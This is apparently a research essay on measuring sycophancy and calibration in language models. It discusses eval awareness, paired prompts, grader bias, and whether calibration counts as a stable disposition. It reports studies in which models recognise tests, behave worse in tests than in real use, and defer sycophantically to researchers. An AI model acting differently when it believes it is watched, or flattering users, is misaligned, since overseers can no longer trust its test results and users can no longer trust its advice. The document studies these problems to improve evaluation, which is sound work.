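Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance.

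A model's behavior in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test measures than on whether it knows it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its score substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the score in opposite directions.

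Tests of sycophancy are especially vulnerable to this problem. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that some misbehaviour in tests comes from models deferring to the researcher. If so, a sycophantic model might resist pressure from an invented user, and score well, because the prompt suggests that a researcher hopes to see resistance.

Paired prompts give some protection against a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because suspicion that affects both versions equally cancels out of the stance effect. They fail if the stated belief itself makes the prompt look like a test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that hand-written prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable, and suggest real conversations as a complement. An experimenter could take conversations in which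 users stated a belief and remove that belief to make the control version.

Graders can also introduce error. Multiple-choice questions don't need a grader, but advice and drafting tasks do, and Batzner and colleagues list bias in model judges among the main weaknesses of automated evaluation. A grader that reads the user's opinion may lean towards it, so the experimenter can delete the opinion before grading and hide which copy of the model wrote the reply. Any remaining bias cancels out if it affects both copies equally, but not if training has given one of them a style the grader favours. The judge that supplied the training reward should therefore not also grade the test.

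Batzner and colleagues also warn that tests with invented user biographies can lead researchers to mistake personalisation for sycophancy. A nurse and a schoolchild who ask about the same drug should receive different replies. The two versions of a prompt should therefore differ only in the user's belief, with age, job and manner kept the same.

Experimenters can measure the stance effect without knowing the right answer, even on a question like whether someone should leave a job. They can describe the same job to the model twice, once with a user who is inclined to leave and once with a user who is inclined to stay, and compare the advice. Some difference is reasonable, because a person's inclination is evidence about what would suit them. But the model's estimate of whether the employer is close to bankruptcy should stay the same, because the user's inclination is not evidence about that.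 Measuring calibration does require known outcomes, which forecasts supply only after a delay and most personal advice never does.

The delay matters because developers replace models quickly. The comparison of released models by Jagadeesh and colleagues includes seven from OpenAI, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. A study that tracks a commercial chatbot for a year will probably end with a different model from the one it began with. Testing across fresh sessions is faster, because the weights don't change between sessions and an experimenter can run a thousand in an afternoon. Only the growth of stored memory and the effects of successive updates require a long study, and for that researchers need either a model whose weights they hold or a developer willing to keep old versions available.

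### Tendencies that appear only in some contexts

Suppose the trained copies state their confidence more accurately on factual questions but not when a user wants help with a business plan. By the definition given at the start, this tendency is too narrow to be a disposition. Yet every disposition depends on conditions. Salt is soluble even though it doesn't dissolve in oil. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it survives a fall, and philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. An instruction to sound enthusiastic might similarly mask a model's tendency to state accurate confidence. If so, the tendency should return when the experimenter removes the instruction.

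A more serious challenge comes from situationists in psychology, who argue that character traits explain much less of people's behaviour than we suppose, because behaviour depends heavily on trivial features of the situation. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which pleasant smells, such as that of cinnamon rolls, made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. The paper points out that many moral benchmarks are open to the same challenge because they assume that language models have stable values. Defenders of character usually reply that the experiments are unsound, or that a trait can be sensitive to the situation.

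The second reply is reasonable but easy to abuse. If we keep adding exceptions to a trait until it fits whatever the person did, the trait no longer predicts anything. Calibration limits which exceptions are allowed, because only some features of a context bear on whether a claim is true. A model should state less confidence when its sources are poor or the question is ambiguous. If its confidence drops because the assistant has a different name or the user's profile mentions a political party, that is evidence against calibration.

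Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets a higher standard, based on Aristotle's idea of character as a stable organisation of dispositions. Zare argues that evaluators' approval of a system's outputs does not show that the system is aligned, and asks for evidence that its dispositions stay stable under disturbance, in new situations and when incentives change. The comparisons above supply evidence of this kind. But Zare also holds that character needs a body whose regulation gives the system something at stake, an accumulated history, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. A language model that starts each session with an empty context has no such history, so by this account it could pass every test and still lack character.

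Calibration doesn't require as much. A thermometer can be reliable without a history or anything at stake, and a user deciding whether to trust a model's 70% needs the same kind of reliability. The range of conditions under which the model stays calibrated matters more to that user than whether its tendency counts as a disposition. Suppose a developer reports a stance effect of 2 points on factual questions, 4 with a saved profile and 15 when drafting documents. A doctor checking a drug interaction could rely on the first figure, but a founder who wants an investor pitch built on a doubtful market estimate should use the third.
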